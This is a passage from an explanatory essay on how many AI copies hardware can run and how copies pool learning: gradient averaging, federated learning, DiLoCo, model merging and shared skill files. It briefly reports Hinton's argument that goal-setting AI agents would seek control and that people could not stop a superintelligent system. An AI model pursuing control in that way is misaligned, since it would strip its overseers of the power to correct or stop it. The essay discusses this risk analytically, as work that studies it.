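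The figure of 143,000 copy-years is too high because it assumes that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it. Dean assumes that chips reach about 40 per cent of their maximum arithmetic speed in training. Epoch AI assumes between 5 and 30 per cent when OpenAI runs its models. At 10 per cent, the figure would fall to about 36,000 copy-years.

Dean's forecast includes a worked example of the trade-off. The forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Dean imagines 1,000 large inference chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes (trillions of bytes) of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes a second. The model has 10 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, so it takes up 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other uses, each chip has 11 terabytes left for working states,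 enough for 440 sessions with contexts of 20,000 tokens, at 25 gigabytes per session. The chip has to read the weights and working states, 16 terabytes in total, for every round of new tokens, and it can do that 45 times a second.

To serve copies faster, the operator can split one model across ten chips, so that each reads its share of the model at the same time, and limit the number of sessions to ten. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

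| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one loaded model | 1 | 10 |
| Sessions per loaded model | 440 | 10 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies together | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

Each copy runs 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many copies, so total output falls to about a fifteenth. An operator would accept that loss only for work where each step depends on the one before, or when there is a deadline. Spreading the model over still more chips would eventually stop making each copy faster, because the chips would spend their time passing results to one another.

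Long contexts also reduce the number of copies. If the sessions in Dean's example held 200,000 tokens each instead of 20,000, their working states would be ten times as large, and the 1,000 chips could serve only about 44,000 slow copies. An agent that has worked for hours on a large program can easily fill a context that long.

Arithmetic capacity alone can give a poor estimate of how many copies a stock of chips can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, reports that by this index the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

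### Estimates of the number

*Counting AGIs* starts from the formula at the head of this section and estimates the compute per copy in several ways. It uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. All its figures for 2030 are forecasts that assume one developer runs copies on its own machines.

- If training compute and compute per token keep the ratio they had for GPT-3, there would be between 7,800 and 90,000 copies, depending on which human speed each copy has to match. The writers call this their least appealing method.
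- If each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, there would be about 22 million.
- If the calculation starts from the tokens that an H100 can produce with GPT-4, scaled down for a model 100 times larger, there would be between 20 million and 225 million.
- If a token costs no more compute than it did with GPT-4, there would be about 6 billion.

The post concludes that the number of copies would probably fall between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, and most of its methods give estimates toward the higher end. It then drops the assumption that one token of AI output is worth one token of human thought. If the AI needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, the third method, at human reading speed, would give 49,500 copies instead of 49.5 million. The token ratio can affect the estimate as much as all the hardware forecasts combined.

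A reader objected in the comments that a developer with such a system would run copies on rented machines as well as its own. It could outbid nearly everyone else for compute because it could turn that compute directly into income, and copies would soon be running on most of the world's chips. That seems right, though a government might forbid it for security reasons.

Dean forecasts far fewer copies for a similar date because the leading company in his forecast also needs its chips for other work. He expects the world to have AI compute equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, with that company using 15 to 20 per cent of it. The company would use only about 6 per cent of its share to run AI researchers, since they would be idle without compute for their experiments. On that basis, he forecasts 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027. For the end of the year, his table lists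 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, while his summary gives about a million at 50 times human speed. Dean calls his estimate of how the company divides its compute a best guess, and the later figures also assume that the model shrinks to a fifth of its size while becoming far more capable.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could deploy on existing hardware, counting only tasks that its models could already do. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference. From this and figures on ChatGPT's use, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output at roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided that by the number of tokens in one person's working day. At the speed of human thought, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equivalent to that of 80 million workers. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's tasks,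 a day's work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, which would reduce the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of a model's tokens are equivalent to one human token, and the number varies by task. For example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would use in thinking through the same job. If Epoch AI had instead divided OpenAI's compute by the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would have found only about 100,000 workers.

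A year later Epoch AI published a forecast for the whole world. According to its *Economic impact of AI*, a page that summarises the institute's reports, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, the most capable ones. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip, from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make. They then estimate the number of agents from tests of how many sessions one chip can serve. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

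Memory limits both how many chips can be made and how many sessions each can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that all three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and that the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Chips also need a data centre with power before they can run, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building or powering data centres could postpone the total capacity.

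| Estimate | What it counts | On which hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Years of work by one copy | One training run, around 2036 (forecast) | About 300 million |
| *Counting AGIs*, 2024 | Human-professional equivalents | One developer's machines (forecast) | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions |
| Dean, April 2025 | AI researchers running at once | 6% of one company's compute, 2027 (forecast) | 300,000 to 1 million |
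| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Human-equivalent workers | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Frontier agents running at once | Chips made with memory shipped 2025–2027 (forecast) | 33 to 171 million |

One of the last two rows covers a single company and the other the world, and they count different things, so the difference between 7 million and 33 million or more doesn't measure growth. A concurrent agent is a running session, however much it gets done, while a human-equivalent worker is an amount of output. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million a second, which at 50 tokens a second per session would be 4.4 million concurrent sessions. By Epoch AI's two conversions, those sessions did the work of 2.4 million to 80 million people, so one agent might equal about half a worker or about 18 workers.

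Li and Bye adjust only for working hours when they convert agents into full-time employees. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the frontier agents would match about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the 1.9 billion cheaper ones would match 8 billion. These figures don't account for the agents' speed, the quality of their work or the time they lose to mistakes.

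### Models that reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have got better answers by training models to write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. Ord argues that this reduces the number of copies that can run at once, because if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task to match a human professional, the same machines can work on only a hundredth as many tasks. AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd made the same argument in 2025. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. If so, scientists would have time to study them, and governments to see them at work, before they spread through the economy.

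Such increases in inference do occur. Ord mentions a test on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. But a user can pay for 1,000 times the normal amount of reasoning on a deep mathematical problem and none extra on a simple question, so the number of copies that can run at once falls steeply for some kinds of work and hardly at all for others.

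The main reply, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes directly to Ord, is that any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A later Epoch AI report, Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye's summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), gives the example of a doctoral-level science exam. In January 2025, a version of o3 could score 75 per cent on it at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

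If prices fell 13-fold a year, a hundredfold increase in the cost of a task would disappear in about 22 months. However, Roodman and Bye find that the decline in the price of a new level of performance slows from a rate of 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Using a different set of prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would take two to three years to disappear.

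*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), however, found that buyers did not get such savings. It used about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers. Adjusted for model quality, prices roughly halved each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The result changed considerably when Zhu removed tests whose questions had probably leaked into training data. That should reduce confidence in every figure based on test scores, including the 13-fold one.

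These findings are compatible if buyers keep moving to newer models that think for longer. Last year's standard of work gets much cheaper, but few people still buy it. The number of copies that can run therefore depends a good deal on how long an ability has existed. When it first appears, Ord's objection may well hold, and the copies may be few and expensive. Two years later, the same ability will probably be cheap enough to run in many copies. Prices are only a rough guide to the cost of running them, since companies can take a profit or sell at a loss. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that costs are falling, though more slowly, with the compute cost of a fixed piece of work dropping at least fourfold a year.

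A second reply, from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, is that using more compute for training implies more copies. This follows from the ratio of 3D. As Ord explains in an appendix, developers who want the most from their training compute usually increase the number of weights and the amount of text by the same factor. Ten times the compute then means about 3.2 times as much of each. Each copy needs 3.2 times as much compute to run, but the developer has ten times the machines, or must keep them ten times as long, so the total work the copies can do also rises by a factor of 3.2. Davidson relied on this when he forecast 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. He assumed that each model would have ten times the weights of the last. For GPT-5 this looks wrong, because Epoch AI estimates that it uses between 50 and 300 billion weights per token, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

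Larger training runs of this kind would offset long reasoning only slowly. Making up for a hundredfold increase in inference would take a hundred times the training text and a hundred times the weights, and so 10,000 times the compute. The reply is stronger when the training itself consists of long reasoning. A developer that trains a model on a million long attempts at hard tasks must have the machines to run them, and can later use those machines for a million pieces of paid work in about the same time.

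Developers may also be able to shift compute from running a model to training it. Ord describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by repeated distillation. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations, and the developers trained its network to predict the result of the search without searching. By the end, the network alone played at about the level of a human professional. If language models could learn in the same way to give immediately the answers they would otherwise reach after long reasoning, each copy would again need little compute to run. Ord thinks this might work but could also stall early.

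### What "effectively unlimited" can mean

No developer can run an unlimited number of copies, because the world's chips can support only so many at any given date, though the exact number is uncertain. A single buyer can still treat the supply as unlimited. A firm that wants 1,000 more coding agents would take up at most 0.003 per cent of the frontier agents that Epoch AI expects the hardware to support, and it will run out of budget or useful work first.

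AI could also provide effectively unlimited labor for a whole profession. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories have around 10,000 staff. Seven million human-equivalent AI workers would outnumber them 700 to one. If AI could do all of their work, the number of researchers would no longer limit progress, but compute for experiments probably would. The same goes for other small, highly skilled groups, such as computer security specialists.

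For the world economy, "unlimited" is an exaggeration, at least for the next few years. Even the 700 million full-time employees at the top of Li and Bye's range would add only about 14 per cent to a working-age population of 5 billion. The efficient model would supply more working hours than humanity does, but those hours may be of little use for jobs that need the best model. Customers also might not pay for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that, at current prices, a fifth of the projected compute would have to earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, while AI companies' revenues are on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand falls short, chip owners will have to cut prices or leave some chips idle.

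## How copies can pool learning by merging changes to their weights

Copies of an AI system improve as a group only if what one learns reaches the others. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and has since won a Nobel Prize, thinks digital machines are far better at sharing what they learn than people are. He gives this as his reason for becoming afraid of AI. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left Google in May 2023 partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

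### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton starts his argument by observing that digital chips need precise manufacture and a lot of power to ensure that any two of them can run the same program in exactly the same way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he describes an alternative that gives up this guarantee, a low-power analogue machine that computes with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. Such a machine could learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain does, but its weights would be useless in any other machine, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. He introduced the term in a 2022 paper on a learning procedure for such machines, where he suggested that mortal computation might be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts.

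A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by teaching a younger machine to imitate its outputs, a form of distillation that Hinton calls slow and painful. Digital weights are immortal in that anyone who has stored them can load them into new hardware. Thousands of machines can also use the same weights at once. Each machine can train on different data and compute how its weights should change, and then all of them can adopt the average of the changes. Hinton writes that this is why chatbots like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

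For years Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to get smarter by becoming more like the brain. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalls suddenly realising that digital systems had something much better than brains have. By May 2023 he was saying that AI would become much more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

To get from better learning to danger, he also argues that an agent able to set its own subgoals will find that more control helps with almost any goal, and that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligent system that sought control. Pooling is his reason for expecting machines to overtake people, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on it. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the transcript of a conference interview, he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent within 20 years,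 and calls such numbers gut feelings.

In the same interview he compares the two ways of sharing by counting bits. A sentence contains about 100 bits of information, while copies with a trillion weights exchange a trillion bits or more when they average their changes. Even at a single bit per weight, one exchange is worth ten billion sentences:

10¹² bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10¹⁰ sentences

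A speaker who produced a sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to say them all.

Hinton has given different figures for this advantage. In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he says that people transfer perhaps 10 bits a second and that machines are billions of times better. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, gives the figure as millions of times. The ratio depends on the speed of the connection between machines. A 10-gigabit connection is a billion times as fast as 10 bits a second, and a 100-megabit household connection is ten million times as fast.

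### How training combines the work of many copies

The method Hinton describes is called data-parallel training, and developers of large models use it routinely. Training works through data in batches, and the weights change once per batch. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe data parallelism as splitting each batch across many devices and then combining the gradients. One round goes like this:

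1. Every copy starts with the same weights, w.
2. The training program gives each of the K copies a different share of the batch.
3. Each copy calculates a gradient from its own share. Call these g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_K.
4. The machines exchange their gradients and compute the average.
5. Every copy makes the same change to its weights.

The update rule for the last two steps is:

new w = w + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) ÷ K

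Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. (Textbooks define the gradient as the direction that increases the error, so their formula has a minus sign.) Developers mostly train language models with a refinement called Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but all the copies still make the same step. Since the copies started with the same weights, they also start the next round with the same weights.

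Splitting a batch among these copies saves time, but a single copy that worked through the whole batch alone would arrive at the same new weights, apart from rounding errors. The copies are therefore less like a team of colleagues than Hinton's description suggests. If one copy can process 10,000 tokens a second in training, it would need about 48 years for 15 trillion tokens, while a thousand copies would need 17 days. A person reading nonstop at average speed would need about 90,000 years.

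The method works for experience as well as text. McCandlish and colleagues mention OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which trained in tens of thousands of simulated environments in parallel, with over a million moments of play in each batch.

### What averaging keeps and what it loses

A model with only two weights can illustrate a possible drawback of averaging. Suppose both weights start at zero and two copies, A and B, each learn one lesson from their own data. The table gives the change to the first weight, then to the second.

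| Copy A's change | Copy B's change | Average of the two | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 | 0, +1 | +0.5, +0.5 | +1, +1 |
| +1, 0 | +1, 0 | +1, 0 | +2, 0 |
| +1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When two copies learn lessons that change different weights, averaging the changes keeps each lesson at half strength. Adding the changes keeps both at full strength, but it applies a lesson twice if both copies learned it. With either method, opposite changes to the same weight cancel out.

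The dilution gets worse as more copies are averaged. If only one copy in a thousand has learned something, the average contains a thousandth of it, so what the coding agent learned about how the payment system handles dates would be almost entirely lost. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton calls the procedure "very democratic", but giving every copy equal weight also means that a discovery made by only one of them has little effect on the result.

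Repeated rounds of training and averaging help with this. After the first average, both weights in the toy model are at 0.5. If the copies see the same kind of data again, each learns the missing half of its change, and the next average brings both weights to 0.75. Another round brings them to 0.875. The merged model eventually learns lessons that recur in the data, but it may not learn one that appears only once.

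Cancellation is often useful, because much of any copy's gradient reflects accidents of the examples it saw. It does harm when two copies learn lessons that are correct in different circumstances. If A works with American dates and B with European ones, a good model needs both lessons and some further weights to tell the cases apart. Data-parallel training can find such an arrangement because it moves in small steps and recalculates every gradient from the merged weights. Averaging the weights of two copies once, after a month of separate training, allows no such adjustment.

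### Identical starts, frequent exchange and fast links

The copies have to start from the same weights. Two networks with different random starts may learn the same job with their internal parts in a different order, so a given weight might help detect commas in one and French verbs in the other. In 2017, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google demonstrated the problem by training two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on a separate sample of 600, and averaging their weights. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different weights, but better than both when they had started from the same weights. This is why Genewein and colleagues restrict the sharing of gradients to copies of the same kind.

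Exchanging gradients after every step also requires very fast links. A gradient for a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 16 trillion bits. A 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 40 seconds to carry it, and data centres shorten this by sending parts of the gradient over many links at once. A 100-megabit-per-second household connection would take 44 hours per exchange, or about 500 years for 100,000 training steps.

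McMahan's group wanted to train models on phones without collecting the owners' data, so they had to use fewer exchanges between the phones and the server. In their method, federated learning, each phone downloads the current weights, trains on its own data for many steps and sends back the result. The server averages the results and sends out new weights. This took 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than averaging after every step, and Google has used it to improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboard.

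The phones' weights drift apart between exchanges, especially when the phones hold different kinds of data. In a 2018 study, Yue Zhao and colleagues gave each simulated device only one class of data. Accuracy fell by up to 55 per cent when each device had recordings of a single spoken word, and by up to 51 per cent when each had pictures of a single kind of object. Giving all the devices a small common sample recovered much of the lost accuracy. This complicates the argument from copying, because copies that all do the same job gain little from pooling what they learn. Pooling would be most useful for copies with very different jobs, but they are also the hardest to average.

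In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to language models with a method called DiLoCo. Each copy trains alone for about 500 steps and then sends only the total change in its weights. The program averages these changes and treats the average as a gradient, adding momentum from earlier rounds. Eight copies matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. The largest of these models had only 400 million weights, but in 2025 Zachary Charles and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion and found that the penalty for splitting the work among several copies shrinks as models grow. By then, the company Prime Intellect had used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-weight model on machines across three continents, keeping their chips busy more than 80 per cent of the time.

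In model merging, copies exchange nothing during training. Developers tune copies of one trained model separately for different jobs, then combine them once at the end. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022) subtract the original weights from those of each tuned copy to isolate the change that tuning made. They then add the changes together, scaled by a factor chosen by testing. On image recognition, models that merged two jobs kept on average about 99 per cent of the separately tuned copies' accuracy, and the best model that merged eight kept about 91 per cent. Prateek Yadav and colleagues (2023) found that part of such losses occurs because opposite changes to the same weight cancel out. Their method discards small changes, picks one direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

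Results with language models are mixed. In 2024 Yadav, working with another team, merged up to eight specialist models at a time, in sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. Larger models lost less skill when merged, and some merged models did better on unfamiliar tasks than a model trained on all the jobs together. But when Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) compared six merging methods on four downloadable language models, only the simplest, which scales the weight changes and adds them, reliably helped. The more elaborate methods usually made the models worse.

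Copies can therefore train apart for quite a while and still pool what they learn, though how well this works depends on how long they were apart and how different their jobs were. None of these methods achieves what Hinton described in the talk Brown covered: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

### What a trillion bits are worth

Most of the bits in an exchange of gradients are unnecessary. Yujun Lin and colleagues found in 2017 that copies could send only the largest changes, save the rest for later rounds, and so reduce the traffic 270- to 600-fold without losing accuracy. They started from 32 bits per weight, so for a trillion weights a 600-fold reduction would leave about 53 billion bits. Hinton's speaker would need about 85 years to say that many bits, instead of 1,600 years.

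The text a copy has just processed sets a stricter limit on how much it can share. The copy calculates its gradient from that text and the current weights, which the other copies already have, so the gradient can't contain more new information than the text does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a copy that has read 10,000 tokens can give the others at most 170,000 bits of new information, however large the file it sends. It could send them the text instead. A speaker conveying 100 bits every five seconds could convey that much in under two and a half hours.

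Sharing a gradient saves the other copies the work of learning from the text, which gives them a large advantage over people. A professor can give a student her whole library in an afternoon, but the student still has to read it. Hinton is right that people have nothing comparable, but his count of bits isn't a good measure of the advantage.

Counting bits also understates the value of human teaching. Hinton himself says that people learn most from surprising words, so that after "fish and", a listener learns more from "cucumber" than from "chips". Bits measure this kind of surprise, but not what the listener can do with the sentence. A surgeon who tells a colleague that this patient's artery runs in front of the bile duct conveys very few bits, but the sentence may change the whole operation because the colleague already knows the anatomy and the risks. The coding agents also share a great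 deal of background, so one sentence about date formats in a copy's context could help more than a trillion-bit average of weight changes that has diluted the same lesson to almost nothing.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar figures. In his book *The Atomic Human* (2024), he estimates that humans communicate at about 2,000 bits a minute. That is roughly three times Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second, but still tiny by a computer's standards. The brain computes an enormous amount and can pass on very little of it. Lawrence thinks this forced people to condense what they know into concepts and stories, and to model one another's minds to judge what a listener needs to hear. On this view, the narrow channel helped make human intelligence what it is, and a machine that can send everything has less need to abstract.

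Lawrence may be right that limited bandwidth pushed people to abstract, but a shortage of weights may push models to do so too. Hinton points out that a model like GPT-4 has perhaps a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion, and has to fit far more knowledge into them, which it can do only by finding what different things have in common. He once asked GPT-4, before it could search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it explained that both are chain reactions on very different scales of time and energy.

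Weight changes can't fully replace abstraction, because they are useful only to copies of the same model. A different model can learn from a well-chosen sentence, and so can a person who wants to check what the machine has learned.

### Why more copies eventually add little

Faster links would not let a group of copies speed up its learning indefinitely. Each copy's gradient is a noisy estimate of the change that all the data together would call for. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, much as polling more voters does, but once the estimate is accurate, further examples only confirm it. McCandlish and colleagues derive a formula for the progress that training makes in one step with a batch of B examples:

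progress = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + B_noise ÷ B)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of single examples' gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A batch a tenth of this size makes 9 per cent of the greatest possible progress, a batch of this size 50 per cent, and a batch ten times this size 91 per cent.

Over a whole training run, this becomes a trade-off between time and computation:

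(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples processed in those steps. Smin is the fewest steps that could reach it, using enormous batches, and Emin is the fewest examples that could reach it, using tiny ones. The critical batch size is Emin ÷ Smin. At that size both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

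Suppose every copy handles an equal share of the batch, and the critical size is enough for 1,000 copies:

| Copies | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 101 |

Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 makes the run 1.8 times as fast for 5.5 times the computation. The next tenfold increase saves only 8 per cent of the time and multiplies the computation by nine. McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for Dota 2. The largest useful batch grows as a model improves and tends to be larger for complex tasks. They expected gradients to be especially noisy when a program learns by trial and error, because chance affects the outcome and it is hard to tell which action produced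 it. Copies that learn long, difficult jobs could therefore pool their learning in larger numbers than copies that learn from text.

Later measurements put the limit for language models much higher. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size only under assumptions that language-model training violates, such as the use of a plain update rule rather than Adam. They measured the limit directly, by starting branches with different batch sizes from saved points in the training of two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They trained each branch for 2 billion tokens and took the limit to be the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. The limit rose quickly from near zero during training and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale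 had underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model in 43 per cent fewer steps, with a slightly better result, by starting with small batches and doubling them as the limit rose.

The size of the model made little difference to the limit, but the amount of training data does seem to matter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments in 2024:

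critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

D is again the number of training tokens. A hundred times as much data raises the limit less than ninefold. For 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a limit of about 36 million tokens, though this extrapolates a hundred times beyond the longest run in the paper. If each copy read one document of 4,096 tokens per round, a batch of that size would use about 8,700 copies. Estimates of how many copies can run at once reach into the millions, but most of those copies would add almost nothing to a single training run of this kind.

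### Fixed weights in use

All this pooling happens during training. Copies that work for customers normally have fixed weights, so they have no gradients to average. Google's phone keyboard is an exception, but its model is very small.

One reason working copies don't usually learn on the job is that training needs more computation and memory than inference. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, and the usual methods need around 16 bytes of memory per weight, where inference needs one or two. A trillion-weight model that learned as it worked would need at least 200 H100s per loaded set of weights instead of 13. Working copies also lack a reliable score to learn from, since a customer can close the window without saying whether the answer was right. And developers would have to retest the weights whenever they changed. Without such tests, a model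 can learn harmful behavior. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, within a day because users had taught it to post abuse.

Present models therefore fall far short of the hourly synchronisation that Bostrom imagined. A discovery that one copy makes while working reaches the weights only if the developer uses it in later training, which may be months away. Until then, it can spread only outside the weights, mostly as text.

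## How models in use pass skills to one another

After an hour of failed attempts, one of the firm's thousand coding agents has worked out that the payment system rejects dates with the day before the month. This lesson can reach the other 999 copies in several ways.

### One lesson, five routes

The quickest way for the agent to share what it learned is to write a note. It adds one sentence about dates to a memory that all the copies can search, and another copy can find it a second later. Usually nobody has to approve the note. It records the conclusion but not the failed attempts, which might have warned other copies about something else.

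The agent could also write a skill file, which is a short document of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent opens when a task calls for it. A skill file for payments might include a program that converts dates and a check to run before sending anything. An agent can write a skill file in minutes, but a careful firm then has an engineer review and test it, which may take days.

The other routes change the model's weights. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller body of data, such as logs of completed jobs. This often takes weeks, but Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, uses its users' interactions to train a new version of the agent's model every five hours. For a smaller model that suggests edits as the user types, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Frequent training of this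 kind teaches the model from experiences that many users share. One firm's trouble with dates would be a tiny part of the data, and training would dilute it much as averaging gradients does.

The developer can use distillation to pass the lesson to a different model. The first model does many payment tasks with the note in its context, and the developer trains the second to produce the same answers without the note. Finally, the developer can add the logs to the training data for its next model, which will reach customers months later. That model may learn only a general habit of checking date formats, which is probably better, since other firms' payment systems may require the day first.

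| Route | What other copies receive | Time | What they miss | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note in shared memory | A sentence or two | Seconds | The attempts behind the conclusion | Often nobody |
| Skill file | Instructions, sometimes with scripts | Minutes to write, hours or days to review | Skills that are hard to put into words | An engineer at the firm |
| Log used for fine-tuning | Changed weights | Five hours at Cursor, often weeks | Lessons that are rare in the logs | The customer for the data, the developer for the weights |
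| Distillation | Changed weights in a different model | Days or weeks | Whatever the sample answers don't show | The owners of both models |
| Next model release | New weights | Months | Most facts about any one firm | The developer, then each customer that switches |

Only the note is close to instant, and it helps only if other copies find it and use it well.

### Do notes and skill files help?

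*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skill files written by human experts. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, which models already know well. Compact files raised the pass rate by 19 points, and exhaustive ones by less than one. The files made results worse on 13 of the tasks.

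Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skill files before starting work. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they had with no files, while human-written files raised the same agents' scores by 18 to 25 points. (In an earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, the average loss was only 1.3 points.) Some agents never opened the files they had written, and some files contained errors stated with confidence. The experiment doesn't quite test whether agents can pass on experience, because they hadn't yet tried the tasks. They could write down only what their weights already contained, which every copy has anyway.

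Agents do much better when their files are revised after they fail. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with the same kind of self-written files, which barely helped. GPT-5.5 solved 90 of 207 tasks with them and 88 without. After each failure, a second agent checked which instructions the first had followed and revised the file, up to five times per task. GPT-5.5 then solved 143 tasks. It solved 59 of the 87 tasks that came from SkillsBench, or 68 per cent, close to the 66.5 per cent that Li and colleagues measured for this model with human-written files. However, the comparison favours the revised files, because Tan and colleagues retested each one on the task that had prompted the revision and stopped at the first success. Some successes may therefore be due to luck, or to instructions that suit only that task.

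With a thousand copies, it matters more whether a file helps with the next task. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports on 21 files that improved results on the tasks the agents had practised on. On new tasks of the same kind, 5 kept the whole improvement, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. The files that failed often turned the solution to one problem into a general rule. In one case, an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one was changed to always create one, and the practice score rose by 5 points while the test score fell by 5. The coding agent could make the same mistake by telling every copy to put the month first everywhere.

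Files can also deteriorate when models maintain them. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models revise experts' files thirty times to improve them, without testing the results. The pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7 points after the first rewrite and by nearly 15 after the thirtieth. To find out what kind of content was lost, they had each model write ten files on the same topic without seeing the expert's. Parts of the expert's file that also appeared in all ten survived 84 per cent of the time, and parts that appeared in none survived only 23 per cent of the time. The models mostly kept what they would have written anyway, so a lesson like the one about dates, which no model could have guessed, is among the first to be lost. Restoring the lost parts recovered much of the lost performance.

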